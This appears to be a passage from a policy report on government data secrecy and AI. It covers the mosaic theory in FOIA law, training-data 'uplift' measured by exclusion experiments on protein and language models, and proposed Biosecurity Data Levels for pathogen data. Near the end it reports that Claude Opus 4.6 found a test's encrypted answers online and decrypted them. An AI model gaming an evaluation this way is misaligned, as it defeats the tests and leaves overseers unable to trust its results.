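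The appeals court's question about the library is the right one to ask about any government dataset, because classifying the government's copy of a compilation achieves little if most of it is already publicly available. Section 1.7(e) does not require an official to ask that question.

### The mosaic argument in court

Compilation cases concern a whole collection, but agencies also use the mosaic argument to withhold a single harmless item, on the ground that an adversary may already have the rest. The idea goes back at least to *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), in which the CIA sought to review a former officer's writing before publication. The court reasoned that a trivial item "may appear of great moment to one who has a broad view". In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a suit over surveillance of anti-war protesters, another appeals court referred to "this age of computer technology" and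 compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces. The Supreme Court endorsed the idea in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about the names of researchers and institutions in a CIA programme. Midpage's summary of *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* cites *Sims* for the point that small pieces of data may reveal sensitive intelligence.

In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jameel Jaffer (2010) writes that nobody disputes that insignificant information can become significant in combination. He writes that the controversy begins when the government treats this as a reason to withhold records, to silence people who would otherwise be free to speak, or to collect information that people would otherwise keep private. The same fact can also support limits on government surveillance. In *United States v. Jones*, a Supreme Court case about police use of a GPS tracker,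 concurring opinions by two justices supported some version of a mosaic approach to privacy, under which the length of the monitoring and the amount of information matter, according to Just Security.

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, made the best-known objection to the mosaic theory in a 2005 article, whose abstract Free Government Information reproduced in *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*. He considers the theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify. An agency claims that some unknown adversary could combine the requested item with other pieces of information, and it doesn't have to identify those pieces. To rebut this, a requester would have to show that no such adversary and no such pieces exist. Pozen also told WNYC Studios in *Sum of Its Parts* that the theory has no natural limit, since almost any fact could be part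 of some mosaic.

His worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government used the mosaic argument to close a whole class of deportation hearings after the September 11 attacks without examining them individually. At the time of the interview, agencies had lost only one FOIA case in which they made the argument, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. The decision in *Florence* had not depended on the argument. In *Gerstein*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on how often the FBI delayed telling people about a search. The court considered for itself whether the totals would help criminals, decided they would not, and ordered their release. Charles Davis, a journalism scholar at the University of Missouri, complained to the Defense Media Network that the doctrine merely "asks government to tell a good story".

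The evidence suggests that courts often accept an agency's case for secrecy even when it is poorly justified. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) examined the sworn statements that agencies submitted in cases about classified records. Courts upheld the government's claims 76.2 per cent of the time when the statements were substandard, and the quality of a statement made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. *Deference Conservation* reports that agencies win about 90 per cent of FOIA cases of all kinds, compared with 60 to 70 per cent under ordinary review of agency decisions. Agencies may win often because they choose their cases well, but that would not easily explain Perlin's finding, which covers all national security claims and not mosaic claims in particular.

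The government has a serious reply. Combining harmless records does expose secrets, and the FBI tried to show it. In 1982 its director, William Webster, published an article about a test called Operation Mosaic, which the D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) describes. Released records, combined with later releases or with what a requester already knew, could reveal the bureau's sources and investigations. Only the agency can see the secret pieces next to the open ones, and it often can't explain the danger to a requester without creating it. Release is also irreversible. (*Shapiro* itself concerned the FBI's search for records about the test, and the judges sent the case back because the bureau had not explained enough.)

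Judges can still require evidence for these claims, and that evidence is easier to get now than when Pozen wrote. An agency that fears a combination can give a capable AI agent the records it proposes to release, along with access to public sources, and ask it for the protected fact. The re-identification experiments did much the same with interviews and film ratings. If the AI finds the secret, the agency has stronger evidence than an affidavit to show a judge in private. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, because next year's AI may succeed, but repeated failures with strong tools should make a judge sceptical of the agency's claim. The results could also support Perlin's proposal that agencies state the probability that disclosure would cause damage, which they cannot honestly estimate from a hypothetical scenario alone.

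### Recent proposals and automated classification

In June 2026 the Pentagon sent Congress the year's most far-reaching proposal to change FOIA, a draft law titled *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain national security information*. It would let the Secretary of Defense withhold controlled unclassified information that would reveal exploitable vulnerabilities in defence operations or programmes, if the public interest in disclosure did not outweigh the harm. The Secretary would have to put each decision and its basis in writing, and state and local governments would have to comply too. The Pentagon says a uniform rule would reduce complexity. The proposal was not a response to AI, and its rationale mentions neither AI nor compilations, but the law could cover a good deal of AI data.

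The effect on compilations could still be large, because the Secretary could withhold a collection of unclassified records without identifying the additional association that section 1.7(e) requires. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the new label would also lack other limits on classification, such as the ban on using it to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment and the expectation that secrets eventually expire. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reported similar worries among transparency advocates, and EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that urged Congress to reject the draft. In its account of the 2021 request, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the Pentagon had made similar requests every year since 2015 and that Congress had refused each one.

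The draft addresses a real gap, since FOIA may require the release of an unclassified compilation even when it is dangerous. But the Secretary would judge both the danger and the public interest, and courts already defer heavily to such judgements. The draft would also cover only the Pentagon's information, while the Genesis Mission relies mainly on the Department of Energy's.

AI is changing how the government handles secrets faster than the rules are changing. *AI is changing both sides of FOIA. Here's how agencies should prepare* (Bisht, 2026) offers three priorities for modernising agencies' FOIA programmes. In October the Pentagon began a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification, after a memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In November the Public Interest Declassification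 Board, which advises the government on secrecy, discussed an Air Force briefing on an Automated Classification Management Environment (brogers, 2026, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*).

Software of this kind could be most useful for detecting the mosaic effect, because it can compare a new document with millions of old ones, which a human reviewer cannot do. Under the present directive, it could only apply existing guidance, and an official would still have to decide about any new association it found. The software would also need protection, because it would produce a list of dangerous combinations, which would be among the most sensitive compilations an agency could hold.

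### Applying the rules to a training set

None of these rules and cases deals with training data, so what follows is inference, and a court might reason differently. If a government laboratory turned 40,000 unclassified test reports on heat-resistant alloys into a training set, whether it added substantive value in Quist's sense would depend on who did the work and what they knew.

Collecting the reports and converting them to one format is clerical work, however long it takes. A program that deletes duplicates also adds nothing, but an engineer who removes measurements because one furnace was faulty is doing what the editors of the *Handbook* do. If the laboratory picks the 600 reports that matter for missile nose cones, readers can learn from the choice what its specialists consider important, much as they could from the order of the titles in *Halperin*. An engineer's note on why each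 sample cracked is new information, while labels that a script copies from a report's title page are not. The expert demonstrations and annotated tasks requested through the Genesis portal are almost entirely added value.

Adding value does not by itself make a training set secret. Under Quist's rule, officials judge the set like any new document and classify it if the added material is secret in itself or becomes secret when combined with the old material. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, which Quist quotes, similarly allows a compilation to be classified if it represents an official evaluation or if its completeness is sensitive. The engineer's notes on nose cones might qualify, but most curated scientific data would not and should not.

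The rules fit less well when the danger lies in what a model learns to do. Suppose an agency publishes satellite images of 23 silos whose locations are all unclassified, and an expert has marked the fences, hatches and access roads in each image. A developer might be able to train an image model on them that finds many of the other 477 silos, whose locations are secret. Those locations are not in the dataset, so it is doubtful that the images "reveal" them under section 1.7(e). An official could instead classify the expert's marks as a description of how to recognise a silo, which seems the better argument, but only if someone notices that the marks are the sensitive part. If nobody classifies them and no other exemption applies, a requester could demand the training set under FOIA even if the agency had decided never to publish it.

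The "substantial effort" argument mostly gets weaker when machines do the compiling, because it assumes that a rival would have to spend about as much as the government did. At the top price in the Hacker News experiment, four dollars a search, 10,000 searches would cost $40,000, far less than 15 person-years of wages. Classifying a compilation that anyone could reproduce for that sum would protect very little. Expert curation is still expensive to copy, especially when it depends on unpublished failed experiments, but it already counts as substantive value and needs no exception. As AI systems take over more labelling and selection, more of that work will count as clerical, and some compilations that deserve protection now will stop deserving it.

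Machines do not remove the effort of requesting records from the government. The 168 requests in *Taylor* would each have gone to an Army office that could count them, and the Pentagon took more than 260 days on average to answer a complex request in 2025, by the Reporters Committee's figures. Such delays are bad for transparency, but they slow an adversary who needs every piece, and a pattern of requests can reveal the adversary. Open release removes both obstacles. If an agency thinks a collection is dangerous only in bulk, it has a better case for controlled access, where it can see who has taken what, than for classification.

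The keystone principle matters more now that compiling is easy. When assembling the pieces took a rival years of work, an agency could leave a few sensitive ones in circulation and hope that nobody would put them together. Now the scarce pieces are those that only the government has, such as unpublished test results or experts' notes. An agency deciding what to withhold should look for those first and assume that somebody has already compiled everything else.

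## How training data adds to dangerous capability

Officials applying the law on compilations consider what a collection would reveal to a reader. But a model trained on that collection might become better at a dangerous task, such as finding missile silos in images, without ever repeating any of the data. To judge that risk, an agency has to estimate how much its data would improve a model and how much the improved model would help someone who wanted to do harm. Most of the evidence comes from biology, where developers have excluded data from training and researchers have measured which abilities the models lost.

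### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a release provides, compared with what was already available. For a dataset D and a particular person, it is

U = A(model trained with D) − max{A(same model trained without D), A(best other means)}

Here A is the person's ability at some harmful task, on any convenient scale, and the other means include rival models, published papers and paid experts. A negative result counts as zero uplift, because the person can ignore a tool that doesn't help.

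Suppose someone scores 60 out of 100 on a test of the task with a model trained on the dataset, and 45 with the same model trained without it. They score 55 with a rival model that anyone can download, and 30 with a search engine. The dataset adds 15 points to their score, but the uplift is only 5 points because they could already score 55 with the rival model. If they could score 65 with the rival, the uplift would be zero.

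How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews studies that compared people using language models with people using only the internet. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without one. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. The best models are now much stronger than those in the trial, and Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk. They expect well-funded states to gain less than other users in relative terms, but point out that a small gain could matter more for people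 who already have specialists and laboratories.

All of these studies compared having a model with not having one. An agency can't learn from them what any single dataset contributed, because none of them varied the models' training data.

### The exclusion experiment

To isolate one dataset's contribution, researchers train two models of the same design for the same number of steps. One learns from all the data and the other from everything except the dataset in question. Both then take tests close to the subject of the missing data, and other tests far from it. If B is the rest of the training data and C is a model's score on the nearby tests, the dataset's contribution is

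Δ = C(B + D) − C(B)

The distant tests show whether the removal damaged the model in general. Δ is the first half of the uplift calculation, and the second half corrects for what people could get anyway.

Three things can distort the result. The first is substitute data. Suppose two agencies hold similar records, and a model scores 20 on a hazardous test if it trains on neither set, 60 if it trains on either one, and 62 if it trains on both. Removing one set lowers the score by 2 points, while removing both lowers it by 42. If each agency ran the experiment with the other's records included, each would conclude that its own release was nearly harmless, but the two releases together would raise the score by 42 points. The agencies should therefore measure how much their data adds to what is public today, and test similar unreleased holdings as a group.

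Generalisation can also shrink Δ. A model may acquire a skill from data that looks nothing like D, in which case withholding D protects very little. The small Δ is then a real finding, not a measurement error, but it may hold only for the model that the researchers tested. A larger model can extract more from the same data, so a dataset's contribution in a small trial may differ greatly from its contribution in a commercial model.

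### Viral data left out of biological models

The best-known exclusion of training data is from Evo 2, an openly released DNA model with up to 40 billion weights. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from across the tree of life. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) because they did not want an open model to spread the ability to design dangerous human viruses.

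The exclusion seems to have worked as intended. Biologists can measure how each of many small changes to a protein affects its function, and a good model should rank the changes in roughly the order the laboratory found. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation for proteins from viruses that infect humans. When they tried to make the model generate such proteins, the output was effectively random. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), an outside test of the 7-billion-weight version, reports an average correlation of 0.034 across 16 human-virus datasets with about 156,000 measured changes.

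The developers of ESM3, a protein model, also removed many viral proteins from the training data of its open version. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that this noticeably reduced the model's performance on virus-related benchmarks. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open version became substantially worse at predicting the effects of changes to viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins.

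A low score on viruses does not prove that excluding viral data from training caused it, because models trained on viral data also find viruses difficult. *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses* compares eight models on 47 viral datasets and reports that they perform markedly differently on these than on non-viral proteins. Part of the reason may be that viral proteins are rare in the usual training data. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) counted about 119 groups of cellular proteins for every viral group. There is also no otherwise identical version of Evo 2 trained with the viral genomes, so, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well an unfiltered version would have done.

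Maiwald and colleagues trained their own pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins and one without, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Every model got the same number of training steps. In the strictest version, they also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones, because these were the most obvious substitutes for the viral data. The table shows how much the rank correlation improved between the smallest model and the largest.

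| Benchmark | Trained on all proteins | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Changes to non-viral proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

Models trained without viral data improved with scale only about a third as much on viral proteins as models trained with it, and lost almost nothing elsewhere. At 3 billion weights, the filtered model scored an average of 0.124 lower than its unfiltered counterpart across 31 viral benchmarks. The gap was 0.068 at 650 million weights and was not statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. An agency that tested only 150-million-weight models would have concluded that viral data contributed nothing to performance on viral proteins.

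The losses also varied widely between virus families, which the averages don't show. For retroviruses the largest filtered model lost 0.342 over six benchmarks, while for another family it lost 0.018 over nine. On the simpler task of filling in hidden parts of a protein, the loss tended to be greatest for the families that the unfiltered model handled best. That makes sense, since leaving out data can only remove what the data provided. A small loss may mean that a dataset is useless for the task, or that models of this size could not yet use it.

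Removing a small set of proteins from the training data had nearly two-thirds of the effect of removing a set 42 times as large. The small set, proteins from viruses that infect humans, made up only 0.11 per cent of the training entries. Removing it raised the 650-million-weight model's error on viral proteins by 0.102 units, while removing all viral proteins and their close relatives raised the error by 0.161. The effect of the narrower exclusion stayed mostly within the viral families that the researchers had removed, which is encouraging for a government that wants to withhold a little data and publish the rest.

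Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, so these numbers are tentative. They also stopped training earlier than the design's original developers had, while the gap between the twins was still growing, so longer training would probably have shown a larger effect. Most important, the benchmarks measure prediction, and no one has established how a higher correlation affects the ability to cause harm. Fine-tuning can partly restore abilities lost by excluding data, so exclusion protects best when the excluded data are also hard to get.

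### Hazardous text left out of language models

General language models learn from text on every subject, so they have many more chances to pick up excluded knowledge indirectly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering still works for these models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about dual-use biology. Their strictest filter removed documents that contained terms from a list of flagged words, which made up 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Checking the documents took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the models.

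O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. On the second version, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though by less than a leading method for suppressing knowledge after training. It did not measurably reduce general ability. An agency that estimated uplift from the original questions could easily have mistaken skill at guessing for knowledge.

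The filtered models could still use hazardous information, answering as well as the unfiltered ones when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a relevant paper with each question. A government therefore gains little by keeping a dataset out of its own model's training if the files stay on a public website, where a model with a search tool can read them. O'Brien and colleagues note that access to the files may provide little uplift if the user could have found and understood them unaided. A model could help more with a long technical archive that a novice could not interpret.

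In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect changes with scale. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. They tried both dropping whole documents and dropping only the medical words and phrases within them.

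When whole documents were removed from the training data, the largest model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. When individual passages were removed instead, it was only as good as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. The loss grew with model size under both methods. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

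Governments already redact documents. Rathi and Radford's result suggests that careful redaction could keep more hazardous knowledge out of a model than withholding whole reports, and lose less of the useful science. The comparison is limited because the researchers removed medical passages from the entire training set, while an agency controls only its own documents. If the redacted facts appear in many other sources, the model will learn them there.

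Evidence from a much more capable model is less favourable to filtering. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares two OpenAI models, the open-weight gpt-oss, which was trained on a reduced share of biology data, and o4-mini, which was not. The two scored about the same on general benchmarks, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but gpt-oss's biology results were in line with the general trend. This is a weaker test than comparing two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered, since these models differ in other ways and OpenAI did not remove all the biology data. But it suggests that a partial filter may achieve very little once a model is capable enough to make the most of the remaining data.

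### Whether models need the data at all

The case for withholding data rests on the assumption that a model needs data about a subject to become good at it. Bloomfield and colleagues, who propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for ranking pathogen data, state this assumption. They also assume that functional data, which measure what a virus does, matter more than its genetic sequence alone. They argue that cells and whole organisms are so complex and noisy that a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its sequence. They concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without functional measurements, and that their scale would need revising if models could generalise well enough from large volumes of sequence data alone.

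There is some evidence that models can learn things their training data omits or barely mentions. The open version of ESM3 was trained without viral sequences, yet Bigot and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still separate viral from cellular proteins using the model's internal representations. Language models have also learned from surprisingly small traces. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. The model that identified Paris from a list of distances had inferred a fact that appeared nowhere in its training data.

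The result on ESM3 is weaker than it appears, because recognising that something is unfamiliar takes much less knowledge than predicting how it behaves. ESM3's open version did badly on the harder task of ranking the effects of changes.

Bigot and colleagues provide a better test of whether larger models close the gap on their own. They examined models from a related family that had seen some viral data. The share of human-virus proteins that the models could reconstruct about as easily as cellular proteins rose from about 5 per cent at 300 million weights to 17 per cent at 6 billion. Two viral families accounted for much of the increase, and several others barely improved. One of the two was the retroviruses, which Bigot and colleagues suggest improved because many retroviral proteins have relatives in ordinary cells, which the models had seen in large numbers.

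If that is right, generalisation depends heavily on whether the training data includes something similar. Retroviruses were also the family on which performance fell most when Maiwald and colleagues removed the viral data, even in models still trained on the viruses' cellular relatives. Those relatives may have helped, but they were far from a full replacement for the viral data.

Greater scale may not make up for missing measurements. Hou et al. (2026) report that as models trained only on protein sequences grow beyond a certain size, they stop improving at predicting fitness and then get worse. In the ESM-2 family, the versions with 650 million and 3 billion weights beat the one with 15 billion. This supports Bloomfield and colleagues' view that functional data contain information that sequences lack, though the finding covers only fitness prediction by protein sequence models.

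The evidence so far suggests that the particular training data matter for specialised biological models. This is less clear for general language models, and the gpt-oss comparison counts against it. General models can also reason at length and look things up, which the exclusion experiments mostly did not allow. A government that withholds data should expect the protection to weaken as models improve, and should repeat its tests when they do.

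### Data as the limiting factor

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (US National Academies, 2025) explains why data matter so much in biology. An AI system can learn chess or Go by playing against itself because the rules are completely known. Nobody knows the underlying rules for most of biology, so a model has to find patterns in large collections of measurements. The report calls high-quality data "a strategic national asset" and gives the example of protein-folding models trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

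The National Academies think it is infeasible to identify in advance a small set of biological data whose removal would prevent risky predictions while preserving related beneficial ones. Their reason is that it is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction. Many supporters of withholding data would reject this conclusion. The National Academies consider the main alternative, removing large amounts of data, impractical and more likely to hinder research. They recommend that federal agencies fund more public data for training AI and maintain it better.

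The exclusion experiments answer part of this argument. Removing 0.11 per cent of the entries had a large and fairly confined effect, so it is possible to identify small sets of data that matter. But the experiments compared viral with non-viral proteins, while the National Academies were concerned with risky and beneficial uses of the same knowledge. A model that cannot predict how a viral protein will change is less useful for designing vaccines, and Maiwald and colleagues' results do not show how to remove the risky ability and keep the beneficial one. For data of this sort, an agency has to choose who gets the ability, which favours controlled access over destroying or ignoring the data.

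If the National Academies are right that a lack of good data limits progress in a field, a government that releases the missing data speeds up everyone working in it, including the few who intend harm.

### Which datasets contribute most

The most important property of a dataset is how hard it is to replace. If public sources contain close equivalents, training on the government's copy will add little capability, even if the subject is alarming. A reviewer can ask whether a competent developer could reach about the same performance with public data and a modest budget. If so, withholding the dataset mostly slows researchers down.

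Scarcity and production cost are useful signs that a dataset would add to dangerous capability, provided the reviewer considers what the data would cost to produce today. Compiling existing information is now cheap, but measurements from a facility that only one or two governments have are as expensive as ever. Simulated results can look scarce but be easy to reproduce if the simulation code is public.

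Data labelled with function are probably the next most important. These records link a design, a material or an organism to a measurement of how it performed, including the failures that scientists seldom publish, so a model can learn from them what works and what doesn't. The evidence for this property is less direct than for the others, because the exclusion experiments removed plain sequences and ordinary text, and none removed labelled measurements alone. It consists of Bloomfield and colleagues' argument about biological complexity and the poor returns to scale that Hou et al. describe. An agency should treat the importance of functional labels as a good working assumption that still needs testing.

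The size of a dataset is a poor guide to how much it adds to dangerous capability. Viral proteins make up less than 1 per cent of the groups that Bigot and colleagues counted, yet models trained without them missed most of what they would have learned about viruses from greater scale. Petabytes of routine observations may add nothing to dangerous capability, while a few thousand well-chosen measurements can add a lot. An alarming title is also a poor guide, because general accounts of dangerous subjects are plentiful on the internet and models have usually trained on them already.

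An agency is in a better position to measure uplift than most of these researchers were. Its unpublished data are missing from every public model, so a model trained without them already exists. Staff could take a strong open-weight model into a secure facility, continue training one copy on the dataset and another on the same amount of unrelated data, and compare the two on tests of the ability they are worried about. This costs far less than training two models from scratch, although data added late in training may affect a model differently from data included throughout. Staff should also compare the result with the best rival model available, as the uplift formula requires.

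A large gain in such a trial is a strong reason to withhold the dataset from open release, but finding no gain is weaker evidence that release is safe. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, the three smaller model sizes showed no gain from viral data, while the two larger sizes did.

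## Pathogen and biosurveillance data

Public-health agencies hold two kinds of data whose release could cause serious harm. Pathogen data, such as viral genomes and laboratory measurements of what a virus does, can teach a model skills that would help someone make a more dangerous pathogen. Surveillance data, such as hospital reports and sewage tests, show how a country detects outbreaks, and therefore where it would detect one late.

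Agencies have to check pathogen data and biosurveillance data in different ways. Staff can test pathogen data by training a copy of a model on them and seeing whether it gains a dangerous skill. A list of monitoring sites would pass the same test, because a model would learn no biology from it, but a hostile reader could learn a lot from the places missing from the list. Many collections contain both kinds of data, since a record in a sequence archive usually gives a date, a place and a host along with the genome.

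### The Biosecurity Data Levels

In 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. After a conference marking the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, partly by controlling access to data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, developed that call into a proposal to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data. The researchers had endorsed only the general call, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they endorsed the proposal itself.

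The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). In a more detailed version, Bloomfield and colleagues match each level to a type of access.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed, with logs and download limits |
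| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or escape diagnosis | Only for people with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening before access, in a secure research environment with stricter monitoring |

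A record ranks higher on the scale if its virus family could do more harm or if the record links the virus's genes to its behaviour. A genome alone, from a virus that infects people, is at BDL-1. The same genome with measurements of how well the virus spreads is at BDL-3, and it may reach BDL-4 if the virus is a variant that spreads better than its natural relatives. The ranking is based on the assumption that a model needs such measurements most.

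The levels therefore depend on what a model could learn, and the name of the pathogen matters much less. US law has mostly worked the other way. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous organisms, applies to a fixed list of agents and toxins. A list is easier to apply, and two of the researchers discussed the difficulty of classifying by capability in an interview with Lawfare. But a list would restrict harmless records about a notorious virus and miss revealing measurements of an obscure relative. (The levels borrow their naming from the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond. A laboratory with the highest level of containment can produce BDL-1 data.)

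Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vast majority of biological data to be at BDL-0, with no restrictions. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers, for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, put the restricted share at about 1 per cent. Even if the overall share is that small, the restrictions would affect some fields much more than others. A plant geneticist might never be affected, while a laboratory that studies human viruses could find that nearly everything it produces is at BDL-1 or above.

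All four restricted levels concern viruses. Data on bacteria, fungi and toxins stay at BDL-0, even if the organism was once part of a weapons programme. Pannu explained in the interview that a new pandemic virus could do far more damage than a toxin or a microbe that does not spread between people, and that reliable treatments exist for some of the latter. That is a sensible priority for a scheme about pandemics, but a government still has to check BDL-0 records on other weapons agents against classification law and its own review before releasing them.

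### Why control the data and not just the models

Some developers leave viral data out of training, which makes their models much worse at tasks involving viruses. But if the data are on a public website, somebody else can add them through further training. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a test in which some of them continued training the DNA model Evo 2 on the genomes its developers had left out. The model became better at predicting sequences from human viruses that it had not seen.

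The same reasoning makes data controls attractive to supporters of open models, since publishing a model's weights is less risky if outsiders cannot obtain the measurements needed for dangerous fine-tuning. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect common standards for sensitive data to improve the quality of the data that legitimate researchers train on.

The controls mainly target small groups and individuals. In Pannu's view, governments have little reason to use a pandemic virus as a weapon because they would struggle to protect their own people from it. A small group that cannot run the experiments depends on others' results, so even a modest barrier could matter. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it."

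Even a modest barrier has to work. Labenz recalled a report by Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6, unable to answer a test question, found the test's encrypted answers online and worked out how to decrypt them. An agency should assume that AI agents will find anything on the open web, including files that no page links to.

Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary and present them as hypotheses for others to test. Supporters of the idea acknowledge that it has had little testing. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* argues that controls could gain meaningful time, but that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm it. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, considers it an open question whether controls can be limited to data on human pathogens or must cover much more.

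The levels would protect the wrong data if larger models learned to predict a virus's behaviour from genomes alone. The dangerous data would be at BDL-1, which has the lightest controls and is already largely public. So far, the evidence on protein models trained only on sequences suggests that larger models are not learning to do this.

### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to turn the levels into rules. They base the proposal on four principles, each responding to a failure they see in earlier research oversight.

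- **Rules that people can readily apply.** Like cases should get like treatment, with little room for local judgement. Earlier policies on dual-use research left scientists to decide whether an experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious.
- **A neutral arbiter.** The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of basic research, has run many oversight schemes and delegated them to committees at the institutions it funds. Such committees may be too close to the research to judge its risks.
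- **Deadlines and appeals.** NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have few ways to challenge a refusal.
- **Coverage of all scientists.** The main US biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that take NIH money, while much research on pathogens and biological models happens elsewhere.

Under the proposal, a lead scientist would classify an experiment's data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the Board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the Board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Because secure computing on the scale of AI training is expensive, Congress would pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use for a fee.

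The published levels don't yet meet the first principle. Each covers data "reasonably anticipated" to let a model learn something, the phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise in the older policies. They acknowledge that much work remains, and they want the Board to specify virus families, types of data and quantities. A new US policy on pathogen research shows how hard this is. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the federal office for health emergencies, describes it as a single, clear standard in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). But according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules.

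Limits based on quantity would make the rules clearer, but they would bring back the problem that defeated Quist's scale for classified documents. Suppose the Board restricted any set of more than 1,000 measurements of one trait in one virus family. Twelve laboratories could each publish 900 without restriction, and a developer could train on all 10,800. The Board could avoid this by counting similar public data towards the limit. It would then restrict the measurement that crossed the limit but not earlier, equally informative ones. This seems unfair to the last laboratory but protects more than counting each set separately.

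If Congress does not act, Bloomfield and colleagues want the NIH or similar funders to write first versions of the rules. That would be faster, but it would give up two of the principles, because the NIH funds the research and can bind only its grantees. A rule for everyone would have a different problem, because it would limit what scientists may publish from work the government did not fund. Bloomfield and colleagues list free expression among the reasons to be wary of barriers to data.

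The rules would also have to work across borders. Data posted in one country are available everywhere, so a strict country would gain little if another with good laboratories published everything. Pannu thinks China has as much interest as the United States in preventing a pandemic, but countries with a common interest have not always agreed on rules.

### Old data, published and unpublished

The scheme covers only newly created data, so it excludes archives that governments have already published, such as the viral genomes in GenBank, a US archive that anyone can download without an account. Restricting GenBank now would inconvenience honest users and do nothing about the copies that others already hold. Excluding existing data also weakens the scheme less than it might seem to, because the next generation of biological models will probably rely on very large datasets that nobody has made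 yet.

But some data are neither new nor public. A defence laboratory may have decades of measurements from vaccine research, and a veterinary institute may have unpublished trials on animal viruses. A scheme for newly created data would not cover these records, though withholding them would still work because no one outside has a copy. Programmes that prepare old government records for AI are likely to include this material. A government could close the gap by assigning a level to any dataset it considers releasing, whatever the age of the data.

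Converting old data into a training set can also raise the data's level. If a virologist annotates published genomes with how each strain behaved in unpublished experiments, the result is new functional data and should be classified again.

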